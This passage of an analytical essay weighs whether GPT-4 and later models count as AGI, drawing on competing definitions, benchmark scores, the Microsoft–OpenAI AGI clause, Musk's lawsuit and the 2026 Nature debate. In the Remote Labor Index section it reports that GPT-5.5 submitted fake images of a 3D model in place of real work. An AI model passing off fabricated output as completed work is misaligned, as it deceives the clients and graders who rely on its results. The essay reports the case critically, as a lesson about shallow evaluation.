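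The formula also favours planning. In another of their examples, an agent at the foot of a slide can rest for a small reward, or climb for no reward and collect a larger one on the way down. An agent that looks only one turn ahead never climbs, so in the first two turns it receives 1/32 + 1/64, or about 0.05, while an agent that climbs and then slides receives 0.25.

GPT-4 would almost certainly outscore Deep Blue on Legg and Hutter's formula, since it could attempt any game that someone could describe in text. Nobody can say by how much, because no program can calculate K, the Kolmogorov complexity, for every environment. Legg and Hutter offered the formula as a definition, not a practical test, and set no minimum score for general intelligence. They weren't sure that people would score well, because much of the human brain specialises in handling information from the human senses. We therefore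 can't use the formula to determine whether a machine has reached human level.

The weights are also disputed. Legg and Hutter justify them with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. In an intelligence test, for example, the expected next number after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same numbers and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects their use of this principle to define intelligence. The choice of weights matters for GPT-4 because the situations it handled best, such as answering a legal question or discussing a novel, would take very long programs to describe, so success in them would add almost nothing to its score.

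### Doing valuable work and learning new skills

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms people at "most economically valuable work". *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) dates the charter to April 2018. GPT-4 clearly does not meet this definition. OpenAI said at the launch that the model was less capable than people in many real-world situations. GPT-4 also answered prompts one at a time and could not be left to work on a job alone for days.

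Morris and colleagues object that this definition leaves out abilities with no clear market value, such as some artistic creativity. It also seems to require that people use the system for work, though laws or public opinion might stop them from using a capable one. OpenAI could answer the second objection by counting work a system *could* do, but GPT-4 would still not meet the definition.

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles, defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, given its prior knowledge, its experience and how different the new tasks are from the old ones. By this definition, if two people start with the same knowledge and practise for the same time, the one who ends up more skilled is the more intelligent. Chollet argues against measuring skill alone because, with enough training data or built-in knowledge,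 a developer can make a system good at any number of tasks without making it good at new ones.

GPT-4's exam results are weak evidence of intelligence by this definition, because its training text probably contained far more law than any student could read. OpenAI never disclosed how much, so we can't calculate how efficiently GPT-4 learned. We would also have to decide what counts as experience. If all of pretraining counts, GPT-4 learned law very inefficiently. If pretraining is more like evolution, which gave people their starting abilities, then only the examples in the prompt count. GPT-4 looks better by that standard, since 16 worked examples greatly improved its base-9 addition. But it solved only about a quarter of the ConceptARC puzzles, which most people found easy, so it was still much worse than people at learning some kinds of new task.

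### Google DeepMind's levels

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind classified AI systems as narrow or general and separately graded their performance. The table shows their grades for general systems in 2023.

| Level | Required performance on most cognitive tasks | General systems at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
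| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | None |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | None |

The chatbots of 2023 are therefore "Emerging AGI", not "Competent AGI". The original chart also lists the best language models as "Competent" in the column for narrow systems, but only for certain tasks, such as writing short essays and simple code. The team judged that the models were still at the lowest level for most tasks, including mathematics and factual accuracy. The chart doesn't name GPT-4, but GPT-4 was the model behind the paid version of ChatGPT.

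GPT-4's exam results fit this grade. The percentiles compare a model with people who have the relevant skill, so for law the fair comparison is with people who passed the bar exam. Martínez put GPT-4 between the 45th and 48th percentiles of that group, just below "Competent". GPT-4 scored near the top on GRE Verbal but in the bottom 5% on Codeforces. General systems must also be able to learn new skills, which was one of GPT-4's main weaknesses.

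The label "Emerging AGI" is much like the Microsoft team's "early (yet still incomplete)" AGI. Both groups thought GPT-4 was unusually broad but fell short of most people's idea of AGI. Morris and colleagues thought "Competent AGI" best matched most earlier definitions, and wrote that no public system had reached it.

GPT-4 fully meets one definition from 2023. The AI researchers Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that the leading language models, including GPT-4, were already AGIs because they could discuss a wide range of topics, do many kinds of tasks, work in several languages and learn from examples in a prompt. Morris and colleagues replied that breadth isn't enough if a model can attempt mathematics or programming but doesn't reliably get the right answer.

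Gary Marcus set a far harder test in 2022, with five tasks: understand a film, understand a novel, cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, write a 10,000-line program without bugs, and turn mathematical proofs written in ordinary language into symbolic form. GPT-4 had no body, so it couldn't cook, and its programming scores make it very unlikely that it could write the program.

### Ten abilities and a score of 27%

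In *A Definition of AGI* (October 2025), Hendrycks, Song and colleagues proposed a quantitative definition, under which an AGI has at least the "cognitive versatility and proficiency" of a well-educated adult. Dan Hendrycks had earlier led the work on MMLU, and the paper's 33 contributors included Marcus and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio.

To measure this, Hendrycks and colleagues used the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists built from more than a century of factor analysis of people's test scores. The theory divides general intelligence into broad abilities and divides those into narrower ones. The researchers chose ten broad abilities and gave each a maximum of 10 percentage points.

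| Ability | Examples of what it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Understanding documents, correcting errors | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic, geometry, calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Logic, planning, working out others' beliefs | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Keeping words, sounds or images in mind | 2 | 4 |
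| Long-term memory storage | Remembering yesterday's conversation | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling facts without inventing any | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Recognising and producing images | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Recognising speech, judging rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Reading quickly, reacting quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

By this definition, GPT-4 was a little over a quarter of the way to AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues agreed with Sébastien Bubeck that GPT-4 lacked memory between sessions, which was a large gap. They disagreed with Bubeck's team at Microsoft about reasoning, for which they gave GPT-4 a score of zero.

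That zero is hard to take literally, because GPT-4 got most logical deductions right in Wu and Qiu's tests, even when the premises contradicted common sense. It also scored zero here for calculus, despite earning 4 out of 5 on the AP Calculus BC exam. The likely reason is that each ability is worth only a few points and the standard for earning them is high. A total of 100% represents mastery of everything tested, not the level of an average graduate, so a model with some of an ability can still score zero if it falls well short of the standard.

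The zero for vision applies to the text-only version of GPT-4, not the later one that accepted images. Hendrycks and colleagues intended people to be able to grade a model by hand and accepted that graders could reach different totals. Their website for the definition still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5 in August 2026.

### How much depends on the formula

The total is an ordinary average, so strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that it shouldn't, because in people and in complex machines the weakest part can limit the whole. He uses a family of averages with an adjustable exponent p. If each ability's score s runs from 0 to 1, then

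M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p)

When p is 1, this is the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores pull the result down more. At p = 0 the formula becomes the geometric mean, the tenth root of all ten scores multiplied together:

M(0) = (s₁ × s₂ × … × s₁₀)^(1/10)

A geometric mean is zero if any score is zero, so GPT-4, which has four zeros, gets zero. GPT-5 should also get zero, because it scored zero for storing long-term memories, but Fourati reports 16% because he replaced every zero with one millionth to avoid this result. If he had used one hundredth instead, GPT-5 would have scored about 39% and GPT-4 about 9%. GPT-5's exact result therefore depends mostly on an arbitrary choice of replacement value.

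Fourati's preferred measure averages M(p) over all p from −1 to 1. GPT-4 scores 7% and GPT-5 scores 24%. The measure penalizes gaps heavily. A model with perfect scores for nine abilities and zero for the tenth would score 90% on the ordinary average but only about 38% on Fourati's measure.

Hendrycks and colleagues had warned that a model with a 90% total and no long-term memory would have a kind of amnesia. They recommended reporting all ten scores along with the total. This is sensible, because the best way to combine the scores depends on what the model is for. Long-term memory hardly matters in a model that answers isolated questions, but a model used as a colleague needs it.

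The choice of formula also changes how fast progress appears. Fourati imagined a future model identical to GPT-5 except that its memory storage score rose from 0% to 30%. The ordinary average would rise by only three points, but the geometric mean would rise from 16% to about 55%.

Fourati supports his measure by comparing its results with scores on difficult tests. GPT-5 gets 24% on his measure, which is closer to its scores of 10% to 18% on ARC-AGI-2 than its ordinary average is. GPT-4 gets 7%, which is close to its score of about 6% on another difficult test. This is weak support, since he could instead have compared GPT-4's 7% with its 86.4% on MMLU. None of these formulas gives GPT-4 a score near 100%, so the dispute matters more for measuring progress than for deciding whether GPT-4 was an AGI.

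### Do tests made for people suit a text model?

Much of the ten-ability test requires sight, hearing or quick reactions. Visual and auditory processing account for 20 points, and 8 of the 10 points for working memory involve sounds or images. GPT-4 earned both of the working-memory points that involved only text. At least half of the tasks in the speed category test reactions or perception, such as answering as soon as a signal appears, and one requires drawing circles quickly with a mouse.

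It seems wrong to call a system less intelligent because it lacks a sense. A person born deaf might lose most of the 10 points for auditory processing, but nobody would conclude they were less generally intelligent. But Hendrycks and colleagues set out to measure the full range of a well-educated adult's mental abilities, and a machine that can't follow a spoken conversation lacks an ability most adults use every day.

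The tests of the senses lower GPT-4's score, but they aren't the main reason it fails. Excluding the 20 points available for vision and hearing and the 8 for non-text working memory, it scores 27 out of 72, or 37.5%. Excluding the 10 points for speed as well, it scores 24 out of 62, or about 39%. Its biggest remaining losses are in reasoning and long-term memory, abilities a text-only model could have.

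Burnell and colleagues also list ten abilities, but they leave out speed, which they recommend measuring separately because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. Their list includes attention and "metacognition", which is knowing and controlling one's own thinking. They would give the same tasks to a representative sample of adults who had finished secondary school, then report the percentage of people a system beats on each ability. A system below the middle of the human range on even one ability would count as having a significant weakness. GPT-4's lack of lasting memory would probably put it in that group, but Burnell and colleagues published only made-up example profiles, with no scores for real models.

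A theory of human abilities may not suit language models, because psychologists grouped the abilities by which scores rise and fall together in people, and models' scores may follow a different pattern. Ilić and Gignac expected to find four groups of abilities in models' scores, but the scores didn't fit that arrangement. A test that measures a broad ability in people may therefore measure something narrower in a model. For example, a high mathematics score might be weaker evidence of reasoning in a model than in a person.

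### The clause that depended on AGI

The definition of AGI affected Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology. When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in July 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. Willison recounts that Microsoft would lose its commercial rights if OpenAI achieved AGI. The definition in OpenAI's charter was too vague to settle whether OpenAI had done so, since it doesn't specify how to measure "most economically valuable work" or how autonomous a system must be.

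In December 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed in 2023 that OpenAI would reach AGI only when it had systems that could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. GPT-4 clearly did not meet this standard. But the standard had little to do with intelligence, since a narrow technology such as the iPhone can also earn billions, as Hendrycks and colleagues point out.

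OpenAI and Microsoft changed the procedure in October 2025 to require a panel of independent experts to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. The panel's decision could have ended some of Microsoft's rights, including those to OpenAI's confidential research methods. The contractual definition of AGI stayed the same in February 2026, according to a joint statement.

Two months later, on 27 April, Microsoft (2026) announced that it would have a non-exclusive licence to OpenAI's models and products until 2032. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a limit, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison and The Decoder concluded that this ended the AGI clause, which meant the companies no longer needed to agree on what AGI was.

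### Musk asks a court to decide

Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, had tried to use the clause against the company when he sued it in a San Francisco court on 29 February 2024. In *Complaint* (Musk, 2024), he argued that GPT-4 was already "an AGI algorithm", so Microsoft had no right to it, and he asked the court to declare that GPT-4 was AGI.

His evidence included GPT-4's bar exam result, which he gave as the 90th percentile, its GRE Verbal score and a 77% score on a test for wine experts. He also quoted the Sparks paper's description of GPT-4 as an early and incomplete AGI, and noted that Microsoft's own researchers wrote it. Bubeck's team had made that claim to interest other scientists, but he used it to argue for cancelling part of Microsoft's licence.

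The complaint loosely described AGI as a machine with "intelligence for a wide variety of tasks like a human". GPT-4 arguably meets that description because of its breadth, but exam scores and a cautious sentence from the Sparks paper don't show that it met OpenAI's much stricter charter definition. The Decoder also pointed to GPT-4's weak reasoning on GAIA, a test for AI assistants.

No court appears to have ruled on whether GPT-4 was AGI. Musk dropped the suit a day before a hearing on whether to dismiss it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk drops lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman*. He then sued in federal court. The new complaint, which legalpdf published in *Musk Challenges Legality of OpenAI's Microsoft Deal*, again asked for a ruling that GPT-4 was AGI, and asked for the same ruling on later models, including GPT-4o. OpenAI and the other defendants denied that any of these models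 was AGI.

Courthouse News reported that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed Musk's claim that his emails with OpenAI's founders amounted to an express contract, but let an implied contract claim go ahead. By the trial in spring 2026, the case had narrowed to breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, according to NPR's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). The jury did not have to decide what AGI was for either claim.

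On 18 May the jury found that Musk had waited too long to sue. The verdict was advisory, but the judge accepted it the same day, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The court also dismissed the claim against Microsoft (Fortune, 2026). TechRadar's *Elon Musk's legal war with OpenAI ends in utter defeat* notes that the jury never considered the substance of the claims because it decided the case on timing. Musk said on X that he would appeal (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

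### "AGI has arrived"

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, about four months after the AGI clause ended. Axios reported the launch slogan in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was more guarded at a press briefing. Siegler, in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes him as calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and saying it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". In a separate interview, Brockman said he personally thought "we're there".

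Three days after the launch, Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived". Nvidia is a major partner of OpenAI, so both men had a commercial interest in the claim. Neither said which definition he was using or named a test that Astra had passed. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* reports Marcus's reply that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Forrester thought Astra qualified as AGI, and accused critics such as Marcus of changing the standard for AGI to something closer to superintelligence.

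Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age he was very confident that an eight-year-old could do some trivial things that Astra couldn't. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney said the claims about Astra had serious flaws when judged by OpenAI's own definition of AGI.

The AGI Society, a research organisation, then compared Astra with the tests researchers had proposed over the years. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) assumes that the field has no generally accepted test. It cites results such as Astra's 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well a model operates a computer. But nobody had directly tested Astra on some other abilities that researchers consider part of general intelligence. For Alan Turing's imitation game, the society could cite only results from earlier GPT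 models.

It also warned against combining the achievements of different systems. According to OpenAI, a more capable internal model produced the company's Navier–Stokes proof, and Astra then helped formalise and check it. The proof is therefore evidence of what OpenAI's technology can do, but not that Astra could have produced it.

Marcus prefers a list of ten tasks that he drew up with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. They said in advance that completing at least eight would be strong evidence of general intelligence. Such a list is narrower than most definitions, but it lets both sides agree on what counts as success before they see the results.

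Astra's case is strongest under Chollet's definition of intelligence, because it usually learned unfamiliar games in fewer moves than the median person. But it did much worse when the software around it kept only its notes. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing a system with all its built-in tools, which supports using the higher of the two scores, though they concede that a model's apparent intelligence then depends partly on what its developers attach to it. Astra's case is weaker under OpenAI's charter, which requires a system to outperform people at *most* economically valuable work. The society's list includes tests of professional work, but none of them measures whether Astra meets that standard.

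## Can good performance alone show that a machine is intelligent?

We can't observe another person's intelligence directly. We call a colleague intelligent because that best explains why she can follow arguments, notice mistakes and cope with unfamiliar problems. Some researchers argue that we should apply the same standard to machines and call a language model intelligent if it does what intelligent people do, even if we don't know how it works.

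The strength of this argument depends on what else could explain the performance. Bayes' rule shows how:

new odds = old odds × p(performance | intelligent) / p(performance | not intelligent)

Suppose 80% of people who understand the law pass the bar exam, while only 5% of people who don't understand it pass. A pass then multiplies the odds that a person understands the law by 16. Suppose also that a machine that understands the law would have the same 80% chance of passing, but a machine with no understanding would have a 40% chance, because it can draw on so much published legal text. A pass then only doubles the odds that the machine understands the law. These numbers are invented, but both sides could accept this reasoning. They disagree mostly about how well a machine could do without being intelligent.

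### The argument in 2023

In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023), Agüera y Arcas and Norvig compared the chatbots of the time with ENIAC, a computer completed in 1945. ENIAC was slow and unreliable by later standards, but people could program it to do many kinds of calculation, and it is now recognised as the first general-purpose electronic computer. They argued that language models had become general in a similar way. Unlike Deep Blue, which could only play chess, a language model can attempt a task its developers never thought of if someone describes it. One of their examples is asking for "equiantonyms", an invented word for opposites with the same number of letters, such as "give" and "take".

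They put little weight on exams, because developers often tune models to the kinds of questions on the test. They agreed that the models of 2023 weren't qualified to be lawyers or doctors, and they wanted tests with new questions and concepts.

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig insisted that passing a good enough test should settle whether a machine is intelligent. Some critics say that a general intelligence must work in a certain way, for example by manipulating explicit symbols according to logical rules. The two rejected this kind of criticism, which they called "prescriptive." They argued that if a machine without explicit symbols passes a test and we still doubt its intelligence, we should improve the test.

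Their best point is that users could give the models new instructions. GPT-4 could attempt almost any task in text, which no chess computer could, but it often failed. For example, base-9 addition takes only a sentence to describe, but GPT-4 got most of the sums wrong without worked examples.

### The argument in Nature

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) gave the fullest version in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment published in Nature that February. The four work at the University of California San Diego, in philosophy, computer science, linguistics and data science. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their informal starting definition, a system that "can do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". They acknowledge that any exact threshold would be arbitrary.

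According to Erika Johnson's account for the university, they look for breadth across subjects such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and for depth within each. They do not require a general intelligence to be perfect, master every subject, work like a human brain or outperform people, since no person is perfect or masters everything.

They then sort the evidence into three levels. The lowest is holding an ordinary conversation, as in Alan Turing's imitation game. For this level they cite a 2025 experiment in which people judged GPT-4.5 to be human 73% of the time. The second is expert performance, such as a gold-medal score at the mathematical Olympiad. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which few people ever achieve. They conclude that the leading models have reached the first two levels, and that we credit people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence.

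The comment also answers ten objections, including the claim that language models are "stochastic parrots" that only recombine their training text. Mindplex's *Turing's Ghost in the Machine* (2026) reports Chen and colleagues' reply that models had solved new mathematical problems with no published answer. This is their strongest answer, because it makes memory a less likely explanation. In a discussion of *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, one commenter insisted that models can only fill gaps between examples they have seen, and saw no reason to expect original proofs from them. Models produced such proofs later that year, which was a clear counterexample.

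Another objection is that language models have no model of the world. Chen and colleagues answered that having one requires only being able to predict what would happen under different circumstances. By that standard, GPT-4 had a patchy world model, because it stacked eggs under a laptop sensibly but balanced a full glass of water on a marshmallow.

They argued that a model can be intelligent without setting its own goals, since the Oracle of Delphi would be intelligent if it answered every question correctly, even though it spoke only when consulted. They also argued that a model doesn't need a body, since Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech without being any less intelligent. But Hawking grew up able-bodied, so his case shows that a person can remain intelligent after losing movement, not that a mind could develop without it.

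Daniel Story, commenting on Daily Nous, pointed out that the definition refers to almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, which arguably include controlling a body and deciding what to work on. Chen and colleagues chose human abilities as the standard, so they can't easily call it bias when critics point to one that is missing. They could reply that "almost all" allows a few exceptions, but they would then need to say how many.

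Chen and colleagues' answer to the objection about slow learning is also incomplete. Children learn a concept from a few examples, while a language model needs vast amounts of text. Chen and colleagues compared this to two chess masters who reached the same level, one in ten years and the other in one, and said they are equally good players. The two are equally good at chess, but we would expect the faster learner to do better if both had to learn a new game, and learning new things is a large part of what most people mean by general intelligence.

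### A machine that looks up every answer

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine meant to show that good performance can never be enough to prove intelligence. Its programmers write down every sensible conversation that could fit into an hour. When someone types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that matches the exchange so far and prints the next line. It would converse as well as a person, but the only intelligence involved would be the programmers'.

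Nobody could build this machine. Even with only ten sensible choices for each word, a 1,000-word conversation would require 10¹⁰⁰⁰ entries, and the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. The philosopher Tim Maudlin, who raised the same objection to Chen and colleagues on Daily Nous, thinks the size is irrelevant. In his view, if an unintelligent system could in principle produce the right answers, then right answers don't guarantee intelligence.

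He is correct that good performance doesn't guarantee intelligence, but the argument from performance only needs intelligence to be the best explanation. A table larger than the universe is a terrible explanation of what a real machine does, because no real model has nearly enough weights to store an answer to every question it might receive. Maudlin added that language models are proof that an unintelligent system can be much smaller than Block's, but this assumes they are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute.

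A partial version of Block's machine, one that stores answers to common questions and works out the rest badly, is much more plausible. GPT-4 seems to have done something like this on the Project Euler puzzles, where it gave correct answers to many of the older problems but solved none of the newer ones. Looking up answers can therefore partly explain particular scores, and researchers can test for it with new questions.

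Maudlin's other argument is better. He thinks it is reasonable to ask more of a machine that engineers have trained on human text than of a person who gives the same answers. He compares this to shoppers, who can tell at a glance that an apple grew on a tree, but not if they know that a factory makes convincing imitations. By Bayes' rule, good performance is weaker evidence of intelligence in the machine, because the machine has more ways to perform well without being intelligent. This justifies harder tests for machines, and Chen and colleagues are wrong to treat every such difference in standards as bias.

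*The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* (Salvaggio, 2026) traces the Nature argument to functionalism, the theory that mental states are defined by what they do. But functionalists usually consider what states do inside a system as well as the system's output. They can deny that Block's machine thinks, because it has no beliefs or plans that affect one another, and still leave open whether a language model thinks.

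### The same answer by a different route

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* (2026), the long version of their reply in Nature, that very different processes can lead to the same behaviour. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to distinguish photographs with people in them from photographs without, even when the photographs were new to them, but nobody would conclude that the pigeons could reason about people.

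Their more relevant example is an experiment in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. The final ratings often agreed. But when the evidence was thin or contradictory, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models usually gave a confident answer even when the prompt mentioned the uncertainty. Quattrociocchi and colleagues take this as a sign that the models were producing plausible-sounding answers instead of weighing evidence.

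It may be, but the researchers found the difference by looking at what the models did in difficult cases. The pigeons' limits would also show up as soon as someone tested them on another task that used the concept of a person. Both examples show that a match on one task is weak evidence, but they leave open whether a wide enough range of tasks would reveal the difference.

The experiment does weaken one of Chen and colleagues' answers. They excused models' false statements because people also have false memories and assert them confidently. A commenter on Daily Nous replied that a philosophy professor could say roughly where her knowledge ends, and that her mistakes would probably fall there. If models show equal confidence in their right and wrong answers, they lack an ability that people use constantly, even if both make the same number of mistakes.

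Quattrociocchi and colleagues also argue that claims of AGI rest on benchmarks, although the term originally meant flexible competence in many environments. They cite Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence in support. But that formula adds up the rewards an agent earns, regardless of how it earns them, so it defines intelligence as performance over a far wider range of situations than any benchmark covers. Their argument is therefore stronger against relying on existing tests than against judging intelligence by behaviour.

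Some good evidence about existing tests comes from medical research in which models still answered questions correctly when key information was missing, then became unreliable after small changes to the questions. When a model answers correctly without the information it should need, we have reason to wonder how it reached the answer.

### Is a language model a black box?

In another reply, a letter to Nature titled *AI and the human mind*, Vannacci (2026) rejects the comparison with people, objecting that Chen and colleagues treat both people and language models as black boxes, judged by their output. Nobody fully understands how the brain produces thought, so intelligence is our best explanation of what people do. But engineers built language models and know that they work by statistically predicting the next token. Vannacci thinks this already explains the models' behaviour, so we don't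 need to add intelligence. On this view, to establish AGI, someone would have to show that the known mechanism can't fully account for what a system does.

No computer program could pass that test if we took it literally, because everything a program does follows from its code, data and input. People might eventually fail it too. If neuroscientists one day explained every human decision by the firing of neurons, they would have shown how human intelligence works, and people would still be intelligent.

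"Next-token prediction" is also only a partial explanation, because it describes what a model was trained to do but not how the model does it. A network could predict the number after "27 + 62 =" by remembering that sum or by adding. To find out which, engineers have to examine the network itself, as Anthropic's researchers did when they found features for "small" and "opposite" that Claude used in three languages. The leading models of 2026 have also had extensive reinforcement learning, so they were trained to produce correct results as well as likely words.

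In *Intelligenza umana e LLM*, Vannacci grants that a model's inner workings are enormously complex, but argues that a system with a known design and objective is complicated rather than mysterious. He is right that we know things about models that we don't know about brains. We should use that knowledge, for instance by discounting an exam score when the exam was in the training data. But it doesn't follow that we can already sufficiently explain how a model finds a new proof.

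### Long tasks and real work

The critics also relied on claims about what models couldn't do. In early 2026 Quattrociocchi and colleagues wrote that language models lacked lasting goals, struggled with long tasks, and needed people to set up, check and correct their work. Later results show that some of these claims are out of date.

The research organisation METR measures how long a task models can handle. As *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) explains, its researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks and then try models on the same ones. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. METR estimates it from a curve that can be written as

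p(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the horizon and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50%. If β is 1, a model with a horizon of 27 hours would complete 80% of tasks that take a person 6.75 hours.

AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) gives a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, one of the best models when Chen and colleagues published. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the best public models at up to 27 hours. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the newer one comes from a harder set of tasks. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, also calculated that a systematic error in the human times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 either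 way, so the 27 hours could be anywhere from 12 to 62. But the rate of growth hardly changed in any version of the analysis. The blanket claim that models struggle with long tasks is no longer true.

However, most of METR's tasks involve software and have answers that a program can check. Reinforcement learning works best on such tasks, so models may have improved at them more than at other work. METR also tried tasks that need judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

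The Remote Labor Index is better evidence of breadth. *AI打工大排行* (新智元, 2026) describes it as a set of 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, animation, audio production and data analysis. Half took a professional more than 11.5 hours. Human judges compare each result with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The best system produced acceptable work on 2.5% of the projects in October 2025 and 16.1% in July 2026. In November Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

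That is a huge improvement in about a year, in fields where a program can't check the answer, but the best model still failed on more than half of the projects. Some of the progress also came from the software around the models. In the July test, a second agent played a demanding client, opened the files and sent faulty work back for correction. A commenter on Leiter Reports had asked what "it" refers to when people ask whether it is intelligent. That question matters in practice here because the score belongs to the whole arrangement, not to a single model.

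The index also shows that superficial judgements of performance can mislead. On one project, GPT-5.5 submitted fake images of a 3D model, and a judge could detect the fakes only by opening the 3D model itself. AI judges overestimated GPT-5.5's success rate almost threefold.

Results from ordinary workplaces are less impressive. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, looked at the length of tasks that models complete 80% of the time, comparing extrapolations from METR's work with data from inside OpenAI and Google. The extrapolated lengths were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Some gap is to be expected, because real work is messier than a test, with unclear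 instructions and colleagues to consult. New employees also struggle with this, but they usually improve within weeks.

### What would change each side's mind?

Quattrociocchi and colleagues want a model to stay reliable when conditions change slightly, recognise when it doesn't know something, and carry skills into a new field without special tuning. A model could show all of this through its behaviour. GPT-6 Astra's success with unfamiliar games meets some of these requirements. A harder test would place one model in several different jobs for a few months, without custom software, and have the employers grade it as they grade their staff. If it did well, these critics could object to little except the process behind its performance.

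When another commenter asked Maudlin whether he would ever count a machine as intelligent on its output alone, he replied, "No, of course not." He would need to know that the machine works in a way suitably similar to human thought. A commenter on Leiter Reports pointed to research that could help, in which researchers identify a mechanism in a network, alter it, and check whether the answers change as predicted. Such work can show that a model uses a general method rather than a store of examples, but sceptics and believers would still have to agree on how similar to human thought the method must be.

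People who believe that language models have general intelligence need to say what evidence would count against that claim. Chen and colleagues treat having a body, having goals, learning quickly and avoiding false statements as inessential, and each decision is defensible on its own. But if every missing ability counts as inessential, no failure could refute the claim. The obvious remedy is to choose in advance a broad sample of mental tasks that most adults can do, and to give up the claim if models keep failing many of them. Learning an office job from colleagues would qualify, but METR's tests of judgement wouldn't, because most adults can't design a useful AI evaluation either.

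The blog post *Turing cycles* offers a reason why more evidence might not end the argument. It treats human-level intelligence as a collection of related abilities, so AI could have it in one sense but not in another. This view fits the uneven results well. Evidence is still useful, because people can agree on which of the abilities a model has.

### GPT-4 and the models of 2026

Both sides often use evidence about one generation of models to support a claim about another. The conversations with GPT-4.5 and the Olympiad medals date from 2025, so they can't show that GPT-4 was generally intelligent in 2023. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite analyses from 2023 to show that "state-of-the-art systems" can do only a small fraction of the tasks in a typical job. On Leiter Reports, a commenter cited scores of 2% to 14% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, as a sign of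 how far models had to go. Those scores were about a year old, and by November 2026 Anthropic reported 74.2% for Fable 5.2 with tools.

Memory was a plausible alternative explanation for many of GPT-4's best results. The model had trained on text full of exam questions, it solved a much smaller share of programming problems published after its training cut-off, and it became much less accurate when a familiar rule changed. But it still did too well on new combinations and altered tasks for memory to explain everything. Its performance therefore supports the claim that it had some general ability, but not that it could do almost everything a person can.

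Memory is a much weaker explanation for the performance of the best models of 2026. When the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis that November, there was no published proof to recall, and GPT-6 Astra had to work out the rules of its games by playing them. The more serious alternative now is that developers have trained models very heavily on tasks with checkable answers, and that the resulting skill carries over only partly to other work. Results from the Remote Labor Index suggest that a good deal of it carries over, while Epoch AI's tests and METR's judgement tasks suggest that much of it still doesn't.
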